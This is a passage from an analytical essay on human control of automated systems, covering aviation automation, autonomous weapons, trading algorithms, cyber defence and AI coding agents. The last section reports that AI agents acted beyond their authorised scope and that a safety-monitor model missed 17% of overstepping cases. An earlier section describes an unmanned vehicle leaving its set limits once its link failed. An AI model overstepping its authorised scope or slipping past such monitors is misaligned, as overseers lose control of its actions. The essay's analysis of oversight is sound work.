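The assumption that pilots would rescue the aircraft should also have been tested more. A human factors group set up by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the recommendations that followed, and GAMA (2023) lists assumptions about flight crews and pilot response time among its main topics. Sherry (2025) argues that the problem is wider, because many test and certification standards date from the 1960s, when operators commanded the automation directly, but in modern accidents they often had to monitor it and intervene.

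### When has machine authority worked?

The three aviation systems suggest five conditions:

| Condition | Auto GCAS | TCAS at Überlingen | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable trigger | Yes | Yes | No, one sensor could trigger it |
| Clear safe action | Yes, climb | Only if both crews obeyed | No, it could cause a crash |
| Late activation | Yes, within about 1.5 seconds of the last chance | Yes, under a minute before the collision | No, it could act long before any danger |
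| Known order of precedence | Yes | No, the rules conflicted | No, the first crew hadn't been told about it |

A narrow task helps mainly by making the other conditions easier to meet, and it isn't enough on its own, since MCAS had one too. Auto GCAS only needs data on where its own aircraft is, how that aircraft can move and where the ground is. A version that also avoids other aircraft needs data on where they are and what they are doing. AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop both versions, reported that this second version was ready except for a suitable data link between aircraft.

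Even Auto GCAS depends on other equipment. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a former instructor warned against blaming the January 2026 crash of a Taiwanese F-16V on its lack of Auto GCAS. If the aircraft's mission computer had failed, Auto GCAS wouldn't have worked either.

Having a clear safe action is probably the most valuable condition for giving the machine the final say, because it limits the damage when the other conditions fail. An automatic trading halt limits damage in a similar way if a pause does less harm than runaway trading. Emergency braking, which Flemisch's group let a car start by itself, is less clearly safe because the traffic behind may not stop in time.

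### When the machine's action is a weapon

A weapon can have a narrow task and still have no safe action. If Auto GCAS activates by mistake, the pilot gets an unwanted climb, whereas an air defence system that fires by mistake may shoot down an airliner. With q = 0.9 and L_miss = 100, raising L_false from 20 to 300 raises the rule's threshold for acting from 18% certainty to 77%.

Even 77% may be far too low. The rule adds up losses regardless of who suffers them, but many people think it is worse to kill bystanders than to fail to prevent an equal number of deaths. In addition, an F-16 pilot benefits from the system that takes over the aircraft, whereas airliner passengers do not benefit from the weapon that might kill them and never agreed to the risk.

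The trigger is also less reliable because an enemy can try to deceive it, a problem Auto GCAS doesn't face with terrain. A missile crew can use decoys, and an attacker can fly like a civilian aircraft. Good test results are therefore a weaker guide to how a weapon will perform in war than Auto GCAS's 1,670 successful recoveries are to how that system will perform over familiar terrain.

Late activation is useful for weapons only up to a point. The Patriot system that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 would probably have reclassified it if the crew had waited. But an interceptor needs time to reach its target, and a crew that waits too long cannot fire again if the first shot misses. A crew also cannot take back a burst of gunfire, whereas a pilot can stop an automatic climb halfway through.

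Close-in guns such as the Phalanx come closest to meeting the conditions. Over an empty sea, a small object flying fast and low towards a warship is probably a missile, the crew has almost no time, and most shots that miss fall into the water. Firing is not safe when friendly ships are nearby. The Jarrett's gun, for example, hit the Missouri. A weapon that searches a town for fighters would fail nearly every condition, because it would have to judge who people are and what they are doing, and its mistakes would kill civilians.

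Giving a machine authority to *stop* an attack is easier to defend. For example, as a form of soft protection, a ship's combat system could block a launch against an aircraft transmitting a civilian code unless the captain gave a second, deliberate order. This might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, whose civilian code the Vincennes had recorded. An enemy could exploit the rule by transmitting a false code, which is a good reason to let the captain override it. Giving the second order would take a few seconds. That delay is usually acceptable when the captain has several minutes to decide, but not when the ship is five seconds from impact.

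## Can control be exercised before the system acts?

A captain can't study a radar contact when the ship is five seconds from impact, but can decide hours earlier what the ship's guns may fire at. This is *prior control*, in which people set the targets, the area, the duration, and the conditions for firing and stopping, and the system then acts within those limits.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues explain in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that people who decide in advance have time to think and consult others, but know less about the situation the system will meet. Those who decide in real time can know more, if the information reaches them, but may have no time to use it. The chapter recommends making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand while leaving room for last-minute changes.

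### What a warship's crew decides

Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, lets a crew choose how much of an engagement the computer handles. In the most automatic mode, it launches missiles at any contact that meets conditions the crew has entered, without waiting for approval. These conditions work like if-then rules. A simplified rule might cover contacts that approach from the north, fly below 100 metres, travel faster than 250 metres per second and send no friendly code.

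Each limit excludes some mistakes and leaves others possible:

| Limit | Example for a warship | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fast, low contacts heading for the ship | A friendly jet flies the same way |
| Area | No firing towards the rest of the fleet | A friendly ship changes position |
| Duration | Automatic mode until the ship leaves a strait | The danger passes earlier and nobody switches back |
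| Firing | Only if the contact sends no friendly or civilian code | A friendly aircraft's transmitter fails |
| Stopping | The crew can order the system to hold fire | They notice the mistake too late |

Close-in guns leave the crew fewer choices, so the decision to switch on automatic mode matters more. Thales's Goalkeeper gun can also fire autonomously. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, crews use this mode only in open waters against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The US Army uses a version of the Phalanx on land to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. Rounds that miss could fall on people nearby, so engineers designed them, long before any attack, to destroy themselves in the air.

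Soldiers facing a very fast missile oversee the system but don't approve each strike, according to Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). If a detected object is still several minutes away, the crew can investigate it and hold fire.

After an engagement, the crew has to check whether another missile is coming and whether the settings still suit the situation. The next engagement may start within seconds under the same rules. A navy could also change the rules after an accident like the one in which the Jarrett's gun hit the Missouri, for example by requiring crews to leave automatic mode whenever a nearby ship releases chaff.

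### Control across the whole targeting process

The crew is only the last of many people who influence an attack. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice, and examines how armed forces actually work. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) questions the common assumption that an operator who directly controls a weapon has meaningful control over it.

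Suppose a pilot drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud and never sees the building it hits. Analysts have already chosen the building, lawyers have checked that attacking it is legal, and planners have estimated how many civilians might die and picked the size of the bomb. The pilot releases the bomb by hand but contributes little of the judgement behind the attack.

*The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020) places these decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, the work distinguishes 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack, of which only the last are visible. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

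She is right that the final button press is a poor measure of control. But involving many people doesn't guarantee that they control the attack well. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the US Army, describe several ways the army already exercises control in advance. Subordinates restate the mission in a confirmation briefing and explain their detailed plans in a back briefing, and military lawyers review the rules of engagement. Madison and colleagues consider the resulting control acceptable, though not absolute.

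In 2015, American forces mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban target and bombed it, killing 42 people. Madison and colleagues blame inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to follow the rules of engagement. Each additional person who reviews an attack may catch a mistake, but may also assume that someone else has checked.

People who make decisions at earlier stages also can't take account of later events. A lawyer who approves an attack on an empty building on Monday doesn't know that a family will move in on Tuesday.

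### Who makes the moral decisions?

Van Diggelen and colleagues consider control meaningful if people make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values such as safety, privacy and freedom. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made.

A guided torpedo carries out its crew's orders when it hits the ship they selected. It is less clear whether a naval mine is only carrying out orders when it explodes near any ship with a certain acoustic signature, and even less clear for an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever its software classifies as a threat. The chapter concedes that there is no sharp boundary and leaves experts to judge whether a machine has some freedom to interpret its orders. This is a serious limitation because the most controversial weapons are near the boundary.

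The chapter's design framework has three phases, which designers repeat as they improve the system:

- **Analysis.** Designers study the technology and its military context, then work through scenarios with soldiers, ethicists and civilians to find out where values conflict. The scenarios include ones in which things go wrong.
- **Design.** They can forbid autonomy in some contexts, improve the teamwork between people and machines, or give the machine its own model of morality. The last option is controversial, and the technology for it is immature.
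- **Evaluation.** In laboratory tests, they measure whether people feel in control, whether they have enough expertise, time and information, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethical.

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose reusable "team design patterns" for teamwork between people and AI systems. For example, a surveillance drone gets better pictures by flying low, but doing so over civilians invades their privacy. The operator can watch the drone and take over if civilians appear, or set a rule before launch that forbids low flights over civilians. The operator can also combine such a rule with a new decision when the situation arises. The drone could also detect civilians itself and refer the decision to the operator.

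A rule that is set before launch works without a radio link, but only if the drone can recognise civilians. Prior control therefore still requires good perception during the mission, but from the sensors instead of the operator.

The researchers also had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual rescue mission with dog-shaped robots. Some wanted meaningful control but not the extra work of approving many of the robots' actions, which gave the team a reason to rely more on prior control. But the soldiers felt less in control when they didn't know what an unseen robot was doing, and in a workshop a week later they pointed out that missions rarely go entirely to plan.

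This exercise was meant to gather design requirements, so it can't show whether prior control works. The pandemic triage experiment is better evidence, but its result is discouraging. Participants saved fewer patients when they instructed the AI agent in advance than when they worked with it in either of the other two ways.

### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrows a model from medicine in *Meaningful Human Command*. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later can't decide for themselves. An *advance control directive* would record what an autonomous system may do while people can't intervene. Its contents would include:

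- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is suitable for;
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits;
- the laws and other rules that apply;
- the commander's goals, values and willingness to take risks;
- who is responsible for which parts of its behaviour;
- safety procedures, and what to do if the system is damaged;
- the records it has to keep for later review.

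The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They would slow down simulations of fast systems, such as cyber defences, to follow each decision, and speed up simulations of undersea patrols, in which little happens for long periods. The commander in charge would then sign the directive. More senior commanders would need to understand the main decisions and limits, and Devitt suggests that they accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the system.

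The directive would separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. It could also give soldiers near the system a duty to watch it and intervene. Signing the directive would make the commander morally responsible only if they were also capable of making the decision, free to refuse and aware of the relevant facts.

Suppose a directive allows a system to attack only tanks in a certain valley until 18:00, and at 17:00 it destroys a tractor. If the manufacturer had promised that the software could tell tractors from tanks, the manufacturer seems responsible. If the manufacturer had warned that the software couldn't, and the commander signed the directive anyway, the commander seems responsible. If nobody had thought of tractors, the directive wouldn't establish who was responsible, though investigators could see who had approved which tests.

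Medicine also gives reason to doubt that people can exercise control in advance. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations can't cover every possibility. She replies that people can limit what a machine does, and that the machine won't later depart from what they authorised.

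Authorising actions in advance helps only if those actions are still right when the system acts. If the situation has changed, following the instructions can be wrong. The comparison with advance medical directives also fails because the people a weapon might harm have not consented to its instructions, as patients do when they sign directives about their own treatment.

Detailed plans can also fail when soldiers carry them out. According to Devitt, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British at Goose Green in the Falklands War. Madison and colleagues add that the plan was based on an underestimate of the Argentine defenders. Soldiers can notice that a plan isn't working and abandon it, but an autonomous system can do this only if its designers and commander have given it some way to recognise the failure.

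### Telling a robot what to achieve

In a 2026 chapter, also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Adam Hepworth and three colleagues propose giving the machine more freedom. They base their proposal on *mission command*, a military philosophy in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how.

In a fictional example of control exercised in advance, an unmanned vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down by itself, which adds 2–3%.

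Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message fails. It takes the detour anyway. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a good soldier. The detour seems sensible. If the journey normally takes 40 minutes, 7% is less than three minutes, and waiting in the dead zone could have killed the patient. But the limit stopped constraining the system as soon as the link failed, which is when people depend most on the limits they have set. The commander's approval also came too late to affect the decision to leave the route.

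A better order would have covered the loss of contact, for instance by allowing detours of up to 10% as long as the patient was stable. Such instructions matter even more for a weapon. If it may exceed its limits to serve the commander's larger purpose, it might pursue a target out of the permitted area and into a village. An armed system could still have some freedom to choose its route, but the limits on whom and where it may attack should hold whether or not it can contact anyone.

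### When circumstances change

The main objection to prior control is that the facts may change after people decide. After someone activates a weapon but before it fires, a fighter may surrender or be wounded, and so gain legal protection from attack. Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots* reports Gisel's warning that civilians may also enter the area.

The person who activates an autonomous weapon often can't know exactly what it will attack. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), such a weapon applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user doesn't choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the attack. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, warned of a hypothetical weapon whose sensors mistake civilian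 buses for troop transports of a similar shape. It attacks buses over a wide area, and the user can't switch it off.

The weapon has misidentified the bus. It may have identified the surrendering fighter correctly, but the reason for attacking has gone. Better recognition of vehicles would help only with the first problem. A weapon would also need to recognise surrender, which can look like raised hands, a white flag or a crew climbing out of a tank.

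A weapon can hit the right target and still cause unacceptable harm. Head Topics reports Gisel's example of a munition that searches for enemy radars and dives onto one that stands on infrastructure civilians also use.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that no weapon takes effect instantly. An artillery shell that flies for 30 seconds will also hit a soldier who surrenders after ten. This is a fair reply, but it makes the objection a matter of degree. Users have less control over the result the longer a weapon operates without new instructions and the more its surroundings can change in that time.

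### From the open sea to a town

A loitering munition flies over an area in search of a target and attacks when it detects one. Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) notes that these weapons let an operator monitor and intervene. Suppose, however, that nobody does. A simple formula shows how the risk would compare with that of a ship's gun in automatic mode:

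N = r · A · T · f

N is the expected number of times the weapon mistakes something for a target. It depends on the number of harmless objects that enter each square kilometre per hour (r), the area in square kilometres (A), the time in hours (T), and the chance that the sensors mistake one of these objects for a target (f). The figures below are invented.

| | Gun at sea | Munition over a town |
|---|---|---|
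| Harmless objects per km² per hour (r) | 0.01 | 200 |
| Area (A) | 10 km² | 5 km² |
| Time (T) | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Chance of a mistake per object (f) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected mistakes (N) | 0.0004 | 2 |

The risk over the town is 5,000 times as high, although the sensors are equally good. If mistakes happen independently, the chance of at least one during the two hours is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. The real difference is probably larger, because a fast missile over open water is easier to recognise than a vehicle half hidden by buildings. The formula also leaves out fighters who surrender and civilians standing next to a real target.

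For the gun, T is the time it spends in automatic mode, not the few seconds of a missile's flight. A crew that leaves it in that mode for 30 days instead of four hours makes the risk 180 times as high.

Some armed forces already use fully autonomous systems for missile defence on the high seas, where Gisel considers the risks relatively limited. No use of these systems against people is known, according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. In 2021, the ICRC described most uses of autonomous weapons as brief, closely supervised and away from civilians. But it also reported military interest in using them against more kinds of targets, over larger areas, for longer and in cities. Each of these changes increases at least one term in the formula.

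### Can tighter limits solve the problem?

**Shorter missions** leave less time for mistakes. Cutting the munition's flight from two hours to 15 minutes lowers the chance of at least one mistake from 86% to 22%, but it also gives the munition less time to find a real target. If a commander replaces the two-hour flight with eight 15-minute ones, the expected number of mistakes stays the same.

Eight 15-minute missions are safer than one two-hour mission only if somebody checks the area again before each launch. Suppose something important changes there once every two hours on average. Fifteen minutes after a check, there is a 12% chance that the commander's information is out of date, compared with 63% after two hours.

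**Narrowing the area** where a weapon may operate helps most when it keeps the weapon away from civilians. Restricting the weapon to half the town halves the risk to them, whereas moving it to an isolated military airfield could reduce the risk a hundredfold. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest, for example, allowing armed land robots on open battlefields but not in cities. This protects civilians better than it protects surrendering fighters, since fighters may surrender anywhere.

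**Renewed authorisation** means that the weapon must stop unless a person regularly gives it permission to continue. This keeps the decision up to date if the person examines new information each time. But an operator who supervises 30 munitions, each needing permission every ten minutes, has 20 seconds per decision, so control could easily become nominal.

**A supervisor who can abort** is the only one of these safeguards that can respond to a surrender in the last few seconds before an attack. But if a munition dives for ten seconds, the supervisor has to notice the surrender, understand it and send the abort command within that time. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) reports broad agreement that human control should involve more than the ability to abort at the final moment.

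These safeguards differ most when an enemy jams communications:

| Safeguard | Does it work without a link? |
|---|---|
| Shorter mission | Yes, because an onboard clock can end it |
| Tighter area | Yes, if the weapon still knows where it is |
| Renewed authorisation | Only if the weapon stops when no permission arrives |
| Supervisor who can abort | No |

Jamming may also disrupt satellite navigation, so an area limit needs a second way of finding the weapon's position. Limits that still work under jamming restrict where and for how long the weapon can make a mistaken attack, but they can't detect that a fighter has surrendered or that a bus has arrived.

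According to van Diggelen and colleagues, unreliable connections are also one of the main reasons why militaries want autonomy, along with high tempo and large numbers of robots. A supervisor's power to abort is therefore least dependable in some of the situations that make autonomous weapons attractive. Jaura (2026) observes in *When Machines Decide Who Dies* that drones able to continue towards their targets after losing contact are useful when an enemy disrupts electronic control. If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer.

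People have to decide before launch what the weapon will do if the link fails. It seems reasonable for a drone to continue if it loses contact a few seconds before hitting a tank that its operator selected. A munition that is still searching a town should break off if it loses contact, even if this lets the enemy defeat it by jamming the link.

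## What can people control when software acts in milliseconds?

People can't control individual actions of software that acts in milliseconds, but they can limit what it may do, stop it, and repair the damage. Financial markets have the longest public record of how well these measures work. By 2010, the fastest American trading venues could accept, execute and respond to an order in under a millisecond, according to *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010). Schapiro then headed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading.

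### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further falls. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

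In an earlier sale of this size, the company combined manual trading with several algorithms that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it used a single algorithm with a target of selling 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and the whole sale took 20 minutes.

This rule created a feedback loop. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm's target would be to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume rose to 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400, even if traders were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

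| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, sell about 2,000 contracts, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
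| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then recovers |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

Individual shares went through a second crisis after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much the firm could lose, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew. Some traded by hand but could handle only a few securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

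Each firm's pause gave its staff time to think, but it also removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Some of these orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had meant to trade at, and shares sold for a penny. The five-second pause in the E-Mini worked better because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

A pause on one exchange can also fail if trading continues elsewhere. CME Group (2010), which runs the E-Mini market, reported that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several shares, orders moved to other venues and prices kept falling. It also reported that Accenture shares traded at one cent almost two and a half minutes after the E-Mini pause.

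CME Group also objected to the focus on the fund, whose contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. The point about volume is fair, but it is a weak defence of the algorithm, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, when long-term sellers as a whole had outsold long-term buyers by only about 30,000. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants.

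The fund's staff had the most control when they were choosing the algorithm and its settings, before 2:32. A minimum price would have stopped the selling even if no one had noticed the crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, made a mistake that cost it more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

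Knight had stopped using a program called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused an old setting that switched on Power Peg on the eighth server.

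When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for shares it had already traded. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Nobody could have reviewed 1,500 trades a second, but Knight's staff had other chances to prevent or limit the loss:

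- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before the market opened.
- At the opening, senior staff saw positions piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.
- Technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg there too.

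The last mistake shows why it matters to stop a system before repairing it. Knight's technicians had to understand the fault to fix it, but they could have disconnected the system as soon as they knew something was badly wrong. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system.

If Knight's positions grew at a steady pace, disconnecting after five minutes would have left it with about $740 million in unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. An automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped the trading within a second, although a limit that low might also block legitimate trades.

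### Limits, bands, halts and kill switches

American regulators and exchanges adopted or strengthened several controls after the flash crash. They differ in who decides and how much time they provide.

| Control | Who sets it | What triggers it | How it buys time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker, under SEC rules | An order that is too large, badly priced or over the firm's credit or capital limit | Blocks the order until someone has checked it |
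| Price band | The exchanges, with SEC approval | A share price reaching the edge of a band around its recent average | Prevents trades outside the band, and starts a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide halt | The exchanges, with SEC approval | The S&P 500 falling 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |
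| Kill switch | The trading firm or the exchange | A person's command or a broken limit | Blocks new orders and usually cancels those still waiting |

Pre-trade limits are the only one of these controls that can reliably stop a bad order before it reaches the market. The SEC adopted its rule requiring them in November 2010, so Knight was already supposed to have them. But the rule didn't ensure that anyone had connected the limits to the trading software, and the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under the rule.

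Price bands replaced a simpler system that halted trading in a share when its price moved 10% in five minutes. Of the sudden price moves in the year after the flash crash, 17 coincided with news about the company, but Berman (2011), an SEC official, thought many others came from human slips such as a mistyped price. In *Market Structure*, he explains that a short delay before a halt is useful because the market can correct a typing error within seconds, without a five-minute stop.

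A kill switch stops further damage but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. Exchanges can sometimes cancel trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. They chose that threshold afterwards, so traders couldn't know during the crash which trades would be cancelled. The SEC has since approved rules that set such thresholds in advance. But cancelling a trade also cancels it for the other party, who may have relied on it.

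### Do halts calm markets?

A trading halt gives people time to check the news and find buyers, but the prospect of one can also speed up selling. Traders who expect a halt soon have a reason to sell immediately, which pushes prices towards the level that triggers it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The five-second trading pause in 2010 is encouraging, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening. But five seconds is hardly enough for a person to analyse a market, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting new buy orders arrive. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

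Longer halts have a mixed record. The first market-wide halt in the United States, in October 1997, lasted 30 minutes. Prices quickly fell to the next trigger when trading resumed. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. Both triggers went off on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. The Chinese authorities suspended the halts within days.

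In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, American stock markets halted trading four times. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. They also found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, the opposite of the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to trade before a halt. The federation represents the exchanges that operate such halts, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

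*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a less favourable conclusion about trading halts. In its model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the market approaches a halt, and the paper reports that market data support this. A model is useful here because prices usually swing more in a crash anyway, and nobody can observe the same day without a halt.

Differences between the Chinese and American rules probably explain part of the disagreement. China's triggers were two percentage points apart, so after the first halt anyone who wanted to sell that day had to hurry. The first two American triggers are six points apart, and neither closes the market for the day. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests basing halts on volatility instead of price, which in theory weakens the magnet effect.

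How much a halt helps also depends on why prices fell. If a faulty algorithm or bad data drove them down, a halt gives people time to find the mistake. But a halt mostly delays the fall when investors have good reason to think shares are worth less.

Even a five-minute pause can be too short if many shares pause at once, because a trader responsible for hundreds of them can't give each one five minutes of attention. In March 2020, more than 28% of shares listed on the two main American exchanges had at least one individual pause, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

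### Which cyber attacks should software block by itself?

In January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread across the internet by copying itself between vulnerable computers. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At the initial rate, the number of infected computers would have grown more than a hundredfold while an analyst took one minute to approve a block.

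Defenders therefore let software handle some responses alone. Whether they should depends mostly on how easily someone can reverse the response and how much harm a wrong one does in the meantime. This is the expected-loss rule applied to networks. A reasonable division looks like this:

| Response | Can people undo it? | Cost if the alarm is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email attachment | Yes, by restoring it | A short delay | Software |
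| Disconnect one office laptop | Yes, by reconnecting it | One person can't work for a while | Software, if the evidence is strong |
| Disable an administrator's account | Yes, if another administrator has access | Nobody may be able to repair the network | Usually a person |
| Disconnect a hospital's medication system | Yes, but not the harm to patients | Patients may get the wrong treatment | A person, with a backup ready |
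| Erase a server | Only from a good backup | Permanent loss of data | A person |

Commercial products already allow such distinctions. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, which protects company computers, has one setting that removes threats from temporary folders automatically but waits for approval elsewhere. Another setting requires approval only for core folders, such as those containing Windows. Removing a file by mistake from a core folder can disable the computer, but doing so in a temporary folder rarely matters.

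In April 2010, a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus software to treat an essential Windows file as a virus and remove it. Restoring one file is easy in principle, but affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost the network connection that people would normally have used to restore it, so technicians often had to repair the computers in person. Companies should therefore test whether they can undo an automatic response while it is in force.

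Attackers can also exploit automatic blocking. Someone who enters wrong passwords for every employee may lock the whole company out without breaking into anything. One remedy is a block that ends after, say, 30 minutes unless an analyst extends it. But if the analyst is too busy to look, a real attacker gets back in. For critical systems, it is often better to make a wrong block less harmful. A hospital that can dispense medicine from paper records for an hour can safely disconnect its computers much sooner.

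### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent that uses tools can read files, run commands, change software and send messages. Each step usually takes seconds rather than milliseconds, but one task can involve hundreds of steps. Many agents ask for permission before risky steps, and people tire of answering these requests.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show automation bias, since most requests may have been harmless.

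Anthropic also studied how people's habits change with experience, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

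Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible and resembles what traders do. But someone who has turned off permission requests can no longer refuse a step, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. A user who interrupts the agent has noticed something, but may have noticed it too late.

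Independent evidence is more limited but suggests something similar. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, and found that they generally planned the work themselves and supervised the agent closely. The study is better evidence of how careful professionals want to work than of how often they catch an agent's mistakes.

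Asking people to approve fewer actions may improve their control. In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies had built with its models, only about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is right, a person supervising 1,000 actions could examine about 8 carefully instead of approving all 1,000 by reflex. However, an AI model classified the actions, and it could mislabel one that deletes a database as reversible.

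Software can also do some of the checking. Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model to block actions that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the second model missed 17%. It may well catch more than a tired person who approves nearly everything, but it misses too many to be the only safeguard.

In 2026, several developers reported that AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope. Written instructions alone are therefore not a reliable way to keep an agent within limits. An agent without the password to a company's live database can't delete it by misunderstanding an instruction. Having the agent work on a copy of the files also helps, because the user can inspect the finished result before deciding whether to keep it.

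### When a pause or an undo is impossible

Traders, network defenders and users of AI agents control fast software mainly through limits, pauses and recovery. Limits matter most when pauses and recovery aren't available.

Pausing a system doesn't help if the harm is done before anyone can act, as when a program copies a secret file in a fraction of a second. Pausing can also be dangerous. A trading firm that stops in the middle of a hedge may be exposed to large losses, and a crew can't switch off an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air while they decide what to do. Such systems need a safe fallback state that engineers have designed and tested beforehand.

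People can't undo an action once they no longer control its effects. After a data breach, a company can reset stolen passwords but can't make stolen medical records private again. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but someone who sends cryptocurrency can usually get it back only if the recipient agrees to return it. Backups help only if the software that does the damage can't also delete them.

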